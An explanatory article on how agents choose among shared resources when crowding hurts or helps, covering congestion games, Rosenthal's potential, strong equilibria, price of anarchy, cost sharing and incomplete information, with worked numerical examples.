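# How agents with incomplete information choose between shared resources when crowding hurts or helps

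## What makes a shared resource competitive or cooperative?

When drivers choose between two roads into a city, every extra car on a road lengthens the trip for everyone else on it. Firms that choose between two technical standards help each other, because each firm gains when others adopt the same standard. In both cases, many agents each pick one of several shared options without a central authority assigning them, and what an agent gets depends on how many others pick the same option. Economists, game theorists and computer scientists study which patterns of choice are stable, how good those patterns are, and what changes when agents lack some of the relevant facts.

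A *resource* is one of the options agents can choose, such as a road, a server, a market or a standard. Its *load* is the number or share of agents using it. Its *payoff function* gives what each user receives at each load. Much of the literature uses costs, such as travel time, instead of gains; a payoff is then a negative cost. A resource is *competitive* if the payoff per user falls as the load rises, and *cooperative* if the payoff per user rises.

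The same kind of resource can be competitive or cooperative. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, observed that many technologies give better returns as more people adopt them, because experience with them accumulates. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once the designs had been flown for some time. Hydroelectric power can instead become more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, pointed out that many products are worth more to a user when more other people use them. *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs*, by Li, VanDeemen and Savit, gives two simpler examples. When baboons find a tree with a fixed amount of fruit, each gets less if there are more of them. A prospector who finds a rich mine can dig little of it alone, but with partners each miner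 may bring up more ore than any of them could separately.

In a *congestion game*, payoffs depend only on how many agents use each resource. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that each has at least one stable pattern in which nobody randomises. The definition allows crowding to hurt or help. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024) covers both costs that rise with use, as on roads and communication networks, and costs that fall with use, as when users split a bill. In the general version, an agent may need several resources at once, as a driver needs every road along a route, and bears the sum of their costs. In a *singleton congestion game*, each agent picks exactly one resource. *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (2025) defines the competitive case of the singleton game, in which *n*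 agents choose simultaneously among *m* resources and each bears a cost that rises with the number of agents on the same resource.

A pattern of choices is stable, or a *Nash equilibrium*, if no single agent gains by switching while all the others stay where they are. The equilibrium is pure if nobody randomises. A pattern can be stable even when all the agents would do better by moving together.

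### Six agents, two resources

Suppose six agents each choose between A and B. In the competitive version, A gives each user a payoff of 10 minus the number of agents using it, and B gives each user 8 minus the number using it. With four agents on A and two on B, everyone gets 6. An agent who switches would get 5, either as the third user of B or as the fifth user of A. No agent gains by switching, so this split is a Nash equilibrium, and no other split is.

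In the cooperative version, each user of A gets a payoff equal to A's load, and each user of B gets 1.5 times B's load. If all six agents are on A, each gets 6, and an agent who left for B would get 1.5. If all six are on B, each gets 9, and an agent who left for A would get 1, so both patterns are equilibria. The table gives the payoffs for every possible split.

| Agents on A / on B | Competitive: A pays / B pays | Who gains by switching | Cooperative: A pays / B pays | Who gains by switching |
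|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 0 | 4 / – | A users | 6 / – | nobody |
| 5 / 1 | 5 / 7 | A users | 5 / 1.5 | the B user |
| 4 / 2 | 6 / 6 | nobody | 4 / 3 | users of both |
| 3 / 3 | 7 / 5 | B users | 3 / 4.5 | A users |
| 2 / 4 | 8 / 4 | B users | 2 / 6 | A users |
| 1 / 5 | 9 / 3 | B users | 1 / 7.5 | the A user |
| 0 / 6 | – / 2 | B users | – / 9 | nobody |

In the competitive version, any departure from 4 users on A and 2 on B gives somebody a reason to move back towards that split. In the cooperative version, the first move away from it gives the others a reason to follow, so it decides where all six end up. If a B user joins A, that user's payoff rises from 3 to 5, everyone then wants to be on A, and the six end up with 6 each. If an A user joins B, that user's payoff rises from 4 to 4.5, everyone then wants to be on B, and the six end up with 9 each.

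If payoffs rise strictly with the number of users and are the same for every agent, no split between A and B is stable, whatever the exact payoffs. In a stable split, no A user would gain by joining B, so A's current payoff would have to be at least B's payoff with one more user, which is higher than B's current payoff. By the same reasoning, B's current payoff would have to be higher than A's, which is a contradiction. A split can survive if a payoff function has a flat stretch or if some agents prefer A.

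### Spreading out and gathering

When payoffs fall as more agents use a resource, the agents need to spread out. In equilibrium, four of the six identical agents use A, but there are 15 ways to choose those four, and the equilibrium doesn't determine which. If all six reason that A is the better resource and go there, they do badly, getting 4 each. This kind of situation, in which agents do better by choosing differently from one another, is called *anti-coordination*.

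When payoffs rise with crowding, agents need to gather at the same resource, preferably the best one, so it helps if they reason alike. But once they have all gathered at any resource, even a worse one, no agent has a reason to leave alone. Six agents on A may stay there even though they all know that B would give them 9 if they moved together.

Economists draw the same contrast between strategic substitutes, where one agent's choice of an option makes it less appealing to others, and strategic complements, where it becomes more appealing. *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents* (2025) applies these terms to networks in which each agent is either coordinating, and gains from every neighbour who makes the same choice, or anti-coordinating, and gains from every neighbour who makes a different one. The effect of others' choices therefore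 depends on the agent in these networks, whereas in a congestion game it depends on the resource and is the same for all its users.

Arthur showed that history matters a lot when crowding helps and little when it hurts. He imagined an island where cars appear at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. At first the proportions are random, but once one side gets far enough ahead, the remaining drivers join it. A chance event as small as a dog running into the road may decide which side wins. In his formal model, agents arrive one after another and choose between two technologies. The payoff from each is a constant plus a coefficient times the number of earlier adopters. If the coefficient is negative, the technologies share the market, and if it is positive, one of them eventually takes the whole market.

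The six agents behave the same way if they arrive in turn and each chooses the resource that gives it more at that moment. In the cooperative version, the first arrival compares 1 on A with 1.5 on B and picks B, the others follow, and each finishes with 9. If the first arrival lands on A by accident, the second compares 2 on A with 1.5 on B and joins A, as do the rest, and each finishes with 6. In the competitive version, a similar accident does not change the final split. If the first arrival lands on B, the next three still choose A, and the last two complete the split of 4 on A and 2 on B.

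Arthur added in the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo such an outcome. In the example, when all six agents use A, an agent who switches to B alone gets 1.5, so a subsidy for using B would have to exceed 4.5 per user before anyone moved. In the competitive version, agents respond to much smaller subsidies because the two resources already give the same payoff.

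### Payoffs that change direction

Some resources are cooperative when few agents use them and competitive when many do. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, by Michael Youssefmir and Bernardo Huberman of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, includes one in a computer model of agents choosing between two resources. The first resource pays 4 + 7*f* − 5.333*f*², where *f* is the share of agents using it. Its payoff starts at 4, rises to about 6.3 when roughly two-thirds of the agents use it, and falls to about 5.7 when all of them do. The other resource is always competitive and pays 7 minus three times its own share. Both pay 6.25 when three-quarters of the agents use the first resource. The first resource pays more than the other below that share and less above it, so agents who know the payoffs drift back to three-quarters. They therefore keep joining the first resource slightly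 beyond the share at which its payoff peaks, until it pays no more than the other.

The effect of crowding can also change direction abruptly. In a market-entry game, firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market of limited capacity, and payoffs collapse once too many have entered. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) groups these games with congestion games and the El Farol problem, in which people repeatedly decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full. In one of the games that Li and colleagues simulated, agents join one of two groups and only the smaller group earns anything. Each member's reward grows with the square of the group's share of the population, so members benefit from new arrivals until one more would make their group the majority and reduce their reward to zero.

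Whether a resource counts as competitive therefore depends on the range of loads in which it operates. Its total yield also depends on the load, and can rise while the payoff per user falls. In the competitive version of the example, A yields a total of 9 with one user, 24 with four and 25 with five, although each new user lowers what the others get.

### What the agents may not know

So far the six agents have known the payoff functions, the number of agents and the current loads. Agents have *incomplete information* when they don't know some of the facts that determine the payoffs. Research on how such agents choose among resources began partly in computer science. In 1988 Huberman and Tad Hogg, also at Xerox PARC, described networks of computers as computational ecologies. In *The Ecology of Computation*, a short article for the magazine *The Scientist*, Huberman contrasted two ways of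 running programs. In a closed system, a central scheduler with information about the whole system decides what runs where. In an open network, programs migrate between workstations, printers and servers and make their own local decisions, using information that is imperfect and sometimes inconsistent or out of date. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) traces the study of large groups that choose using old information back to the 1988 model.

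"Incomplete information" covers several different gaps, and they do different damage.

**Unknown payoff functions.** Suppose A gives each user 10 minus its load on a normal day and 6 minus its load after an accident. On a normal day the stable split is four agents on A and two on B. After an accident it is two on A and four on B, and everyone gets 4. If the agents have not heard about the accident and split as usual, the four on A get 2 each and the two on B get 6 each. Adopters of new technologies face the same difficulty, and Arthur described them as normally choosing between competing lotteries. When agents hold private clues about the payoffs, such as different traffic reports, stability has to be defined for plans rather than single choices. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each agent has a plan with a choice for each piece of private information it might have, and no agent expects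 to gain by departing from its plan.

**Unknown number or type of rivals.** An agent may know the payoffs from A and B exactly but not how many others are choosing. With ten agents in the competitive version, the stable split is six and four, and each agent gets 4. An agent's type is anything else about it that affects its choice, such as its tastes or the options open to it. Types also matter when agents benefit from gathering. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when firms have incomplete information, even if a better standard is available, but not when firms have complete information and identical preferences. In the six-agent game, everyone choosing A is an equilibrium in any case, but whether agents would actually settle there depends partly on what they know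 about each other's wishes.

**Noisy estimates.** Youssefmir and Huberman distinguish the actual payoff an agent receives from using a resource from the *perceived payoff*, the agent's estimate beforehand. In their model, agents' estimates follow a bell curve around the actual payoff, and the curve's width measures their uncertainty. Errors of a given size matter more when agents need to spread out. At the competitive equilibrium, an agent gets 6 for staying and 5 for moving, so a misjudgement of just over 1 sends it to the wrong resource. In the cooperative version with everyone on B, the payoffs are 9 and 1, so the misjudgement would have to exceed 8.

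**Stale figures.** *Information delay* is the age of the load figures an agent acts on. The figures may have been accurate when they were recorded. Suppose all six agents choose at once using last round's loads, which were three and three. In the competitive version, each user got 7 at A and 5 at B, so all six go to A and get 4 each. The next figures show B empty, where a first user would get 7, so all six go to B and get 2 each, and then they all return to A. In the cooperative version, with the same loads, each user got 3 at A and 4.5 at B, so all six go to B, get 9 each, and stay.

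An agent can also know a lot about a resource but little about what the other agents have learned. In *Similarity of Information in Games*, Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026) hold the quality of each agent's own information fixed and vary only how likely an agent thinks it is that others have seen the same thing. In the games they study, if agents want to match each other, greater similarity enlarges the set of equilibria in which all agents follow the same plan, and if they want to avoid each other, it shrinks that set.

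## Which patterns are stable when payoffs are known, and how good are they?

When every agent knows the payoff functions, the number of agents and the current loads, Rosenthal's theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium whether crowding hurts or helps.

### Rosenthal's potential

For each resource, list what it pays each user at load 1, at load 2 and so on up to its current load. The potential is the sum of all the entries on all the lists. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, writes it as follows, with *Sₖ* for the payoff function of resource *k* and *nₖ* for its load:

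*P* = Σₖ [*Sₖ*(1) + *Sₖ*(2) + … + *Sₖ*(*nₖ*)]

When four of the six agents use the competitive resource A and two use B, A's list is 9, 8, 7, 6 and B's list is 7, 6, so the potential is the sum of both lists, 43.

When one agent moves from A to B, A's list loses its last entry, which is the payoff the agent had before. B's list gains one entry, the payoff the agent has now. The other entries stay the same, so the potential changes by exactly what the agent gains or loses.

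The number of patterns is finite, so one of them has the highest potential. In that pattern, no agent can gain by switching resources on its own, so it is a pure equilibrium. Agents can also reach an equilibrium without planning. If they move one at a time, and only when they gain, each move raises the potential. No pattern can then occur twice, so the moves must end, and they end only where nobody can gain by moving. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who developed the general theory of potential games, named this the finite improvement property.

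The proof works whether payoffs fall with the load, rise with it, or do both, as they do for Youssefmir and Huberman's first resource. It also works when an agent needs several resources at once, because the agent then removes an entry from each list it leaves and adds one to each list it joins. The proof does require that all users of a resource get the same payoff. The claim about improvement also requires agents to move one at a time, because six agents who all switch at once can go back and forth for ever.

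The table gives the potential and the total payoff for each split in the example.

| Agents on A / on B | Competitive: potential | Competitive: total payoff | Cooperative: potential | Cooperative: total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 0 | 39 | 24 | 21 | 36 |
| 5 / 1 | 42 | 32 | 16.5 | 26.5 |
| 4 / 2 | 43 | 36 | 14.5 | 22 |
| 3 / 3 | 42 | 36 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 2 / 4 | 39 | 32 | 18 | 28 |
| 1 / 5 | 34 | 24 | 23.5 | 38.5 |
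| 0 / 6 | 27 | 12 | 31.5 | 54 |

In the competitive version, the potential has one peak, with four agents on A and two on B. In the cooperative version, it has two peaks, with a value of 21 when all six agents are on A and 31.5 when all six are on B, and its lowest point lies between them. Each peak is an equilibrium. When cooperative agents start with four on A and two on B, the first move determines which equilibrium they reach.

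The potential differs from the total payoff because it counts each user at the payoff they would get if no one joined after them. It therefore exceeds the total on a competitive resource, where later users lower everyone's payoff, and falls short of the total on a cooperative resource, where later users raise it.

### One equilibrium or several

The number of equilibria depends on how payoffs change with crowding. When payoffs fall, each further user of a resource adds less to the potential than the user before. If a pattern's potential is below the maximum, some single move then raises it, so all equilibria have the same potential and, apart from ties, the same loads. An example of a tie is three agents on two identical resources, who can settle with two agents on either one.

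When payoffs rise strictly with load and are the same for every agent, all the agents must be on one resource in equilibrium. Gathering at a resource is stable if each agent there gets at least as much as it would get alone at any other resource. Ten resources can therefore give as many as ten equilibria, but there are fewer if some resources' payoffs are too low. For example, if B's payoff were 7 times its load instead of 1.5 times, gathering at A would no longer be stable, because an agent who moved alone from A to B would get 7 instead of 6.

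### Moving as a group

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by moving alone. In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter condition, *strong equilibrium*, which requires that no group of agents can move together so that every member gains.

Ron Holzman and Nissan Law-Yone proved that when each agent picks one competitive resource, every pure Nash equilibrium is also strong. Milchtaich and Zalkind use a similar argument in *Games with Congestion-Averse and Congestion-Seeking Players*. Suppose a group moves from an equilibrium and some resource ends up with more users. At least one member moved there, and that member would have done at least as well by moving there alone. Moving alone brings no gain in an equilibrium, so this member does not gain. Therefore, if all the movers gain, no load can rise, and because the number of agents is fixed, no load can fall either. The members have then only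 exchanged places, so their payoffs add up to the same total and they cannot all be better off.

Stability is harder to achieve if a group will also move when one member gains and the others lose nothing. *Structured Coalitions in Resource Selection Games* (Feldman and Tennenholtz, 2010) gives an example in which no pattern withstands such moves. Three agents choose between two identical resources, and each agent's cost equals the number of agents using its resource. In equilibrium, two agents share a resource at a cost of 2 each, and the third has a cost of 1. If one of the pair joins the third agent, the mover's cost stays at 2 and its former partner's falls to 1. The third agent's cost rises to 2, but it is outside the group and cannot prevent the move.

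If the game repeats, the two can take turns moving, which lowers each one's average cost to 1.5. Feldman and Tennenholtz found that repeated games of this kind may have no strong equilibrium, even with two identical resources. This is less of a problem if only certain fixed groups can act together, such as the employees of one firm. For a single round with identical resources whose costs rise strictly, Feldman and Tennenholtz proved that some pattern withstands even the favours described above, however the agents divide into groups.

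On cooperative resources, a Nash equilibrium is often not strong. When all six agents are on A, five of them can move to B together and get 7.5 each instead of 6. If only four moved, they would still get 6 and gain nothing. When all six are on B, no group can gain by moving, because nobody on A gets more than 6. More generally, when agents are identical and payoffs rise with the load, it is a strong equilibrium for everyone to use the resource that has the highest payoff at full load, because each agent then gets the highest payoff possible in the game.

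### Agents who want different things

Rosenthal's proof works only if all users of a resource get the same payoff from it, but real agents often value the same resource differently. Milchtaich gives an example of competition from biology. In 1979 Manfred Milinski fed six sticklebacks at different rates from the two ends of a tank. On average the fish divided themselves between the ends in proportion to the food, so none could have eaten more by swimming to the other end. But fish may differ in how much they like each kind of food or fear the predators near it.

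Milchtaich therefore lets each agent have its own payoff function for each resource and assumes only that no payoff rises with the load. These games do not generally have a potential, but he proved that they always have a pure equilibrium. The proof adds the agents one by one. Suppose those already present are in equilibrium, and a newcomer takes the resource it likes best. Only the users of that resource are worse off, so only they may want to leave. If one of them moves to its best alternative, the users of that resource may want to leave in turn. Throughout this chain, exactly one resource has one more user than before the newcomer came. An agent that moves is itself the extra user of the resource it chooses. Once the extra user is elsewhere, that resource is at least as good for the agent as when it chose, and the alternatives are no better. Each agent therefore moves at most once, and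 the chain ends. Building an equilibrium for six agents this way takes at most 21 steps.

When all the agents are present from the start, they may fail to settle. With two resources, improving moves always end, but with three, even two agents can cycle. Suppose agent 1 prefers, from best to worst, having resource 1 to itself, using resource 2, using resource 3, and sharing resource 1. Agent 2 prefers, in the same order, having resource 2 to itself, using resource 1, using resource 3, and sharing resource 2. Agent 1 starts on resource 3 and agent 2 on resource 2.

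- Agent 1 joins agent 2 on resource 2, and agent 2 leaves for resource 3.
- Agent 1 moves to resource 1, and agent 2 follows it there.
- Agent 1 leaves for resource 3, and agent 2 goes back to resource 2, where it began.

Each move benefits the agent who makes it, although the two could settle at once with agent 1 on resource 1 and agent 2 on resource 2. Here agent 1 repeatedly makes a move other than its best one. If agents always make their best move, two agents cannot cycle like this, but three can if they move in one particular order. Milchtaich proved that some sequence of best moves leads from any starting pattern to an equilibrium, so the agents eventually reach one if the next to move is chosen at random. This guarantee fails if agents also differ in how much they crowd others, as when a large fish eats faster than a small one. With three or more resources, such a game may have no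 pure equilibrium.

Differences between agents cause more problems when crowding helps. *Pure Strategy Nash Equilibrium in a Group Formation Game with Positive Externalities* (Konishi, Le Breton and Weber, 1997) studies agents who each like an option better when more others choose it, but who may rank the options differently, such as members of a university department choosing between word processors. With two options there is always a strong equilibrium. The proof constructs one by starting with everyone on the first option and moving the largest group that would gain by switching to the second. It then moves the largest group of remaining agents who would now gain by following, and repeats this until there is no such group. Nobody who has moved wants to return, because the option they chose has only gained users and the one they left has only lost them.

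With three options, X, Y and Z, this reasoning fails. The three economists constructed a game with six agents that has no pure equilibrium. Agent 4 always uses X, and agents 5 and 6 always use Z. Agents 1 and 2 start on X with agent 4, while agent 3 is alone on Y. Agent 3 would rather have company, so it joins the pair on Z. Z is now popular enough to attract agent 1. This leaves agent 2 with only agent 4 on X, and it moves to Y because it prefers to be alone there. Agent 3 prefers Y with one companion to Z with three, so it joins agent 2. With fewer users on Z, agent 1 goes back to X, and agent 2 follows. Agent 3 is alone on Y again, and the cycle can repeat. Each departure makes an option less attractive to those who stay, so one departure can set off another, whereas on a competitive resource a departure makes the others more willing to stay.

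An equilibrium exists if each agent's payoff is its own liking for the option plus an effect of numbers that is the same for everyone. This is because adding each agent's liking for its current option to Rosenthal's sum gives a new sum that still changes by exactly the mover's gain. Konishi, Le Breton and Weber also showed that an equilibrium may not exist if the effect of numbers differs between agents. Diverse tastes therefore don't rule out an equilibrium on competitive resources, where they proved elsewhere that even a strong equilibrium exists. On cooperative resources, an equilibrium is guaranteed only under extra conditions when tastes differ.

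When some agents seek crowds and others avoid them, a pure equilibrium may not exist. With one agent of each kind and two identical resources, for example, the seeker keeps following the avoider, who keeps leaving. Milchtaich and Zalkind found that if *n* agents, *s* of them crowd-seekers, choose among *m* identical resources, and there is at least one agent of each kind, a pure equilibrium exists if and only if (*n* − 1)/*m* is a whole number or is less than *s* − 1.

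With six agents and two resources, (*n* − 1)/*m* is 2.5, and a mixed group has an equilibrium only if it includes at least four seekers. Four seekers can share one resource while two avoiders share the other, but with three of each, someone always wants to move. With seven agents, (*n* − 1)/*m* is 3, a whole number, and an equilibrium exists for every mix. If there are at most four seekers, they all use a resource with four users, and any avoider there gains nothing by switching because the other resource would then have four users too. Five or six seekers have one resource to themselves, and the avoiders use the other. These equilibria are seldom strong, meaning that a group of agents can usually gain by moving together. With four seekers and two avoiders, for example, the seekers would all gain by joining the avoiders, because each would share a resource with six users instead of four.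 Milchtaich and Zalkind proved that an equilibrium in such a mixed population is strong only if there is a single seeker.

Agents may also care who uses a resource, not only how many do. *Coalitional Stability in a Class of Social Interactions Games* (Konishi, Le Breton and Weber, 2026) studies games in which the two agents in any pair like or dislike each other equally. These games also have a potential, so they have at least one pure equilibrium, and they can have many. The paper cites a game with 46 players and two options that has 86 pure equilibria. With two options, the pattern with the highest potential is a strong equilibrium if likes and dislikes matter only between agents who choose the same option and don't depend on which option that is. With more than two options, it may not be.

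In one of their examples, twelve agents form four groups of three friends, and each agent gets 2. One member of each group is also friends with the corresponding members of the other groups. These four move together to an unused fifth option and get 3 each, while the eight they leave behind get 1 each. The total falls from 24 to 20. A group of agents, like a single selfish agent, can therefore gain less by moving than the others lose.

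### The cost of ignoring others

Computer scientists measure how good an equilibrium is by comparing its total with the best possible total. The price of anarchy is the worst equilibrium's total divided by the best possible total, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. In the competitive version of the six-agent game, the equilibrium total of 36 is also the highest possible, so both ratios are 1. In the cooperative version, the best total is 54. The agents reach it by gathering at B, so the price of stability is 1, but gathering at A yields only 36, so the price of anarchy is two-thirds. When the totals are costs, the ratios are 1 or more, and a higher ratio means a greater loss.

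With competitive resources, the equilibrium can be worse than the best possible outcome. The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. A very large number of drivers choose between two roads. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it never takes longer than the wide one. In equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road and needs an hour. If half of them took the wide road, the narrow road would take only half an hour, and the average would fall to 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

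At that better split, nobody travels longer than before. But the split is not stable, because each driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching. A driver who joins the narrow road considers only their own trip of *x* hours, but the extra car also delays the drivers already there by a total of another *x* hours. Joining the narrow road therefore adds 2*x* hours of travel overall, which equals the one hour on the wide road when *x* is one half. A toll worth half an hour on the narrow road would lead drivers to choose this split themselves.

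Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that Pigou's example is the worst case. With very many small users and costs that rise linearly with the load, the total cost in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum on any road network. José Correa, Andreas Schulz and Nicolás Stier-Moses later found this short proof. Let *x* be the load on a road in equilibrium, *y* its load in the best pattern, and *c*(*x*) = *ax* + *b* its cost per user, where *a* and *b* are not negative.

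1. In equilibrium no driver can find a cheaper route at current costs. If all the drivers took their routes from the best pattern while each road's cost stayed at *c*(*x*), they would save nothing. Summed over all roads, *x·c*(*x*) is therefore at most *y·c*(*x*).
2. On each road, *y·c*(*x*) exceeds *y·c*(*y*) by *a·y*(*x* − *y*). The product *y*(*x* − *y*) is largest when *y* is half of *x*, so the excess is at most *ax*²/4, which is no more than a quarter of *x·c*(*x*).
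3. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the best total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Three-quarters of the equilibrium total is at most the best total, which gives the ratio of 4/3.

When the number of agents is finite, an agent who switches to a road with load *x* raises its load and faces the cost at *x* + 1, so the first step has to compare *x·c*(*x*) with *y·c*(*x* + 1). For whole numbers, *y*(*x* + 1) is at most 5*y*²/3 + *x*²/3. The equilibrium total is therefore at most 5/3 of the best total plus 1/3 of the equilibrium total, which means it is at most 5/2 times the best total. George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias proved this bound in 2005 and showed that some games reach it.

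Agents that each need several competitive resources at once can get stuck in a bad equilibrium, which cannot happen when each picks only one. This can happen with just three agents and six resources, *g*1 to *g*3 and *h*1 to *h*3. Each agent wants to minimize its total load, which is the number of users on each of its resources, added together. Agent 1 needs either *h*1 and *g*1, or else *h*2, *h*3 and *g*2. Agent 2 needs either *h*2 and *g*2, or else *h*1, *h*3 and *g*3. Agent 3 needs either *h*3 and *g*3, or else *h*1, *h*2 and *g*1. If all three choose the shorter set, nobody shares a resource and each agent's total load is 2. If all three choose the longer set, each *h* has two users and each *g* has one, so each agent's total load is 5. An agent who switched alone to its shorter set would be the third user of one resource and the second user of another, so its total load would still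 be 5. This pattern is therefore stable, although all three agents would be better off if they switched together.

Both bounds assume that delays rise linearly with load, and the loss can be much greater when they rise more steeply. If the time on Pigou's narrow road rises with the eighth power of its load, everyone still takes it and needs an hour. Sending about a quarter of the drivers to the wide road would remove most of the delay on the narrow one, so the price of anarchy is about 3.1. With finitely many agents and equally steep delays, the price of anarchy can exceed 800,000. Mathematicians designed the games behind these figures to be as bad as possible, so the figures don't predict the loss on any actual road.

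### Splitting a fixed cost

Some resources have a fixed cost that their users divide equally. If a network link costs 12, one user pays 12, two pay 6 each and three pay 4 each. Such a resource is cooperative, because each new user makes it cheaper for the others. Elliot Anshelevich and co-authors worked out how good the equilibria of these games are, partly by using Rosenthal's potential.

In terms of costs, a resource with price *c* and *k* users has potential *c* + *c*/2 + … + *c*/*k*, which is *c* times *H*(*k*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*. Its users together pay only *c*. With *n* agents, *H*(*k*) lies between 1 and *H*(*n*), so the potential of any pattern is at least its total cost and at most *H*(*n*) times that cost. The pattern with the lowest potential is an equilibrium. Its total cost is at most its potential, which is at most the potential of the cheapest pattern, which is at most *H*(*n*)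 times the minimum total cost. The price of stability is therefore at most *H*(*n*), which grows slowly, from 2.45 for six agents to about 7.5 for a thousand.

The bound is nearly exact when agents have different alternatives. Suppose six agents can share a resource that costs 1.01 in all. Each also has a private option, which costs 1 for agent 1, 1/2 for agent 2, and so on down to 1/6 for agent 6. If everyone shares, each pays slightly more than 1/6, so agent 6 leaves. The remaining five then pay slightly more than 1/5 each, so agent 5 leaves, and the others follow one by one. All six end up with their private options, at a total cost of 2.45 instead of 1.01. No other pattern is stable. If all the agents had the same options, sharing the cheapest resource would be stable, and the price of stability would be 1.

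The worst equilibrium can be much worse than that. Suppose six agents choose between a resource that costs 1 in total and one that costs 6. If all six share the expensive one, each pays 1. An agent that switched alone would also pay 1, so nobody gains by switching. Together they pay 6 when they could pay 1. With *n* agents and an expensive resource that costs *n*, the ratio is *n*, and it cannot be higher. In equilibrium, no agent pays more than it would by switching alone to the resources it uses in the cheapest pattern. It would pay at most the full cost of those resources, which is at most *n* times its share in that pattern.

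The loss in this last example has a different cause from the loss on Pigou's roads. Each of Pigou's drivers delays others without bearing that delay. Talking would not help them, because a group that moved to the wide road would still need an hour, and all the benefit would go to those who stayed behind. They need a toll or a rule. The six agents on the expensive resource only need to move together. Each would then pay 1/6 instead of 1, and they would stay without a toll or a rule.

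A problem closer to Pigou's can also arise with cooperative resources. When agent 6 leaves the shared resource for its private option, it saves very little and raises the cost for five others. It ignores the benefit it was giving them, much as Pigou's driver ignores the harm he causes. A joint promise to move would not be enough here, because agent 6 would break it. The others would have to pay agent 6 to stay or let it contribute less.

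### Talking in small groups

Agents choosing between identical competitive resources still have to decide who uses which one, even when an even split is both stable and best. Six agents who choose at random between two such resources split three and three only 31% of the time. If each agent loses one unit of payoff for every agent on its resource, including itself, the total loss averages 21, compared with 18 for an even split.

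*Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* examines whether agents do better if they can talk beforehand, but only within separate groups. The paper assumes that a group will agree on an assignment of members to resources, and keep to it, if all members expect the same cost (so nobody envies anyone), no member can gain by breaking the agreement alone, and no other assignment would help one member without hurting another. Each agent assumes that an agent in another group is equally likely to be using any of the resources. The cost of using a resource must rise with the number of users, and each further user must add at least as much to the cost as the one before.

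Under these assumptions, a conversation among everyone can fail. Three agents choosing between two resources would have to split two and one. The two who share would envy the third, and all three might argue indefinitely over who gets a resource alone. If only two of them talk, they avoid this problem by agreeing to take one resource each. The third agent then picks either, and the split is always two and one.

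The general rule is to make each group's size a multiple of the number of resources, except for at most one group smaller than that number. Each large group can then spread evenly, and the members of the small one can each take a different resource. The total cost is as low as possible whichever agreements the groups reach. For example, seven agents with two resources could form three pairs and leave one agent alone. With four agents and three resources, a group of three and a single agent work, but two pairs do not, because one time in three both pairs pick the same two resources and leave the third empty. If the number of agents is a multiple of the number of resources, all the agents can talk together without raising the total cost.

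The case for small groups depends largely on assuming that envy blocks an agreement. The paper considers only agreements that fix who goes where. If three agents drew lots instead, each would expect the same cost before the draw, and the loser would have no reason to break the agreement afterwards. The argument for small groups is therefore strongest where agents have no fair way to draw lots, or where a large conversation is impractical.

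Even with only two agents, one will envy the other if the resources differ in known ways. If one resource costs 10% more than the other at every load, the agents should still use one each, but both will want the cheaper one. This problem disappears if they know that one resource is more expensive but not which, because each agent then expects the same cost from either resource and the two can agree at once.

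## What happens on crowded resources when agents lack information?

A commuter may know every road into the city but not who else will be driving that morning. Game theorists model such situations using John Harsanyi's approach, in which each agent has a private type, such as the amount of traffic it must send or whether it needs a road at all. All agents know how likely each combination of types is, but each sees only its own type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, an agent judges its plan by these probabilities and by whatever its own type reveals about the others' types.

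### A rival who may be absent

Suppose there are two possible agents, each present with probability *p*, independently of the other. Resource A gives a payoff of 3 to a lone user, or 1 to each user if there are two. Resource B gives 2 to a lone user, or 0 to each user if there are two. An agent that is present must choose a resource without knowing whether the other agent is present.

If the rival, when present, picks A with probability *q*, a present agent expects 3 − 2*pq* from A and 2 − 2*p*(1 − *q*) from B. When *p* is at most 1/2, A is at least as good whatever the rival does, so a present agent always picks A. When *p* is higher, an agent whose rival always picked A would prefer B. If both agents use the same strategy, each must then pick A with probability (1 + 2*p*)/(4*p*), which makes the two resources equally good.

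| Chance that each agent is present | Chance that a present agent picks A | Its expected payoff | Its expected payoff if presence were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8125 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last column assumes that a lone agent takes A and gets 3, while two agents who know of each other each pick A with probability 3/4 and expect 1.5. At *p* = 0.8 this averages 1.8, so not knowing whether the other agent is present lowers a present agent's average payoff by 0.1. A lone agent sometimes picks B even though A is empty, and averages 2.81 instead of 3. Two present agents both pick A more often than they would if they knew of each other, and average 1.42 instead of 1.5.

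When *p* is above 1/2, there are also equilibria without randomising, in which one agent uses A whenever it is present and the other uses B. They then get 3 and 2, which is better for both than randomising, but they need some way to decide who uses which. The agent on B still loses by not knowing when its rival is absent, because it would switch to A on those days.

Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs*, extended this kind of uncertainty to any congestion game and any number of agents. They proved that there is always an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. When an agent changes its choice, Rosenthal's potential changes by exactly that agent's gain or loss for every possible set of present agents, and absent agents affect nobody. The average of the potential over all these sets therefore changes by the agent's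 expected gain or loss.

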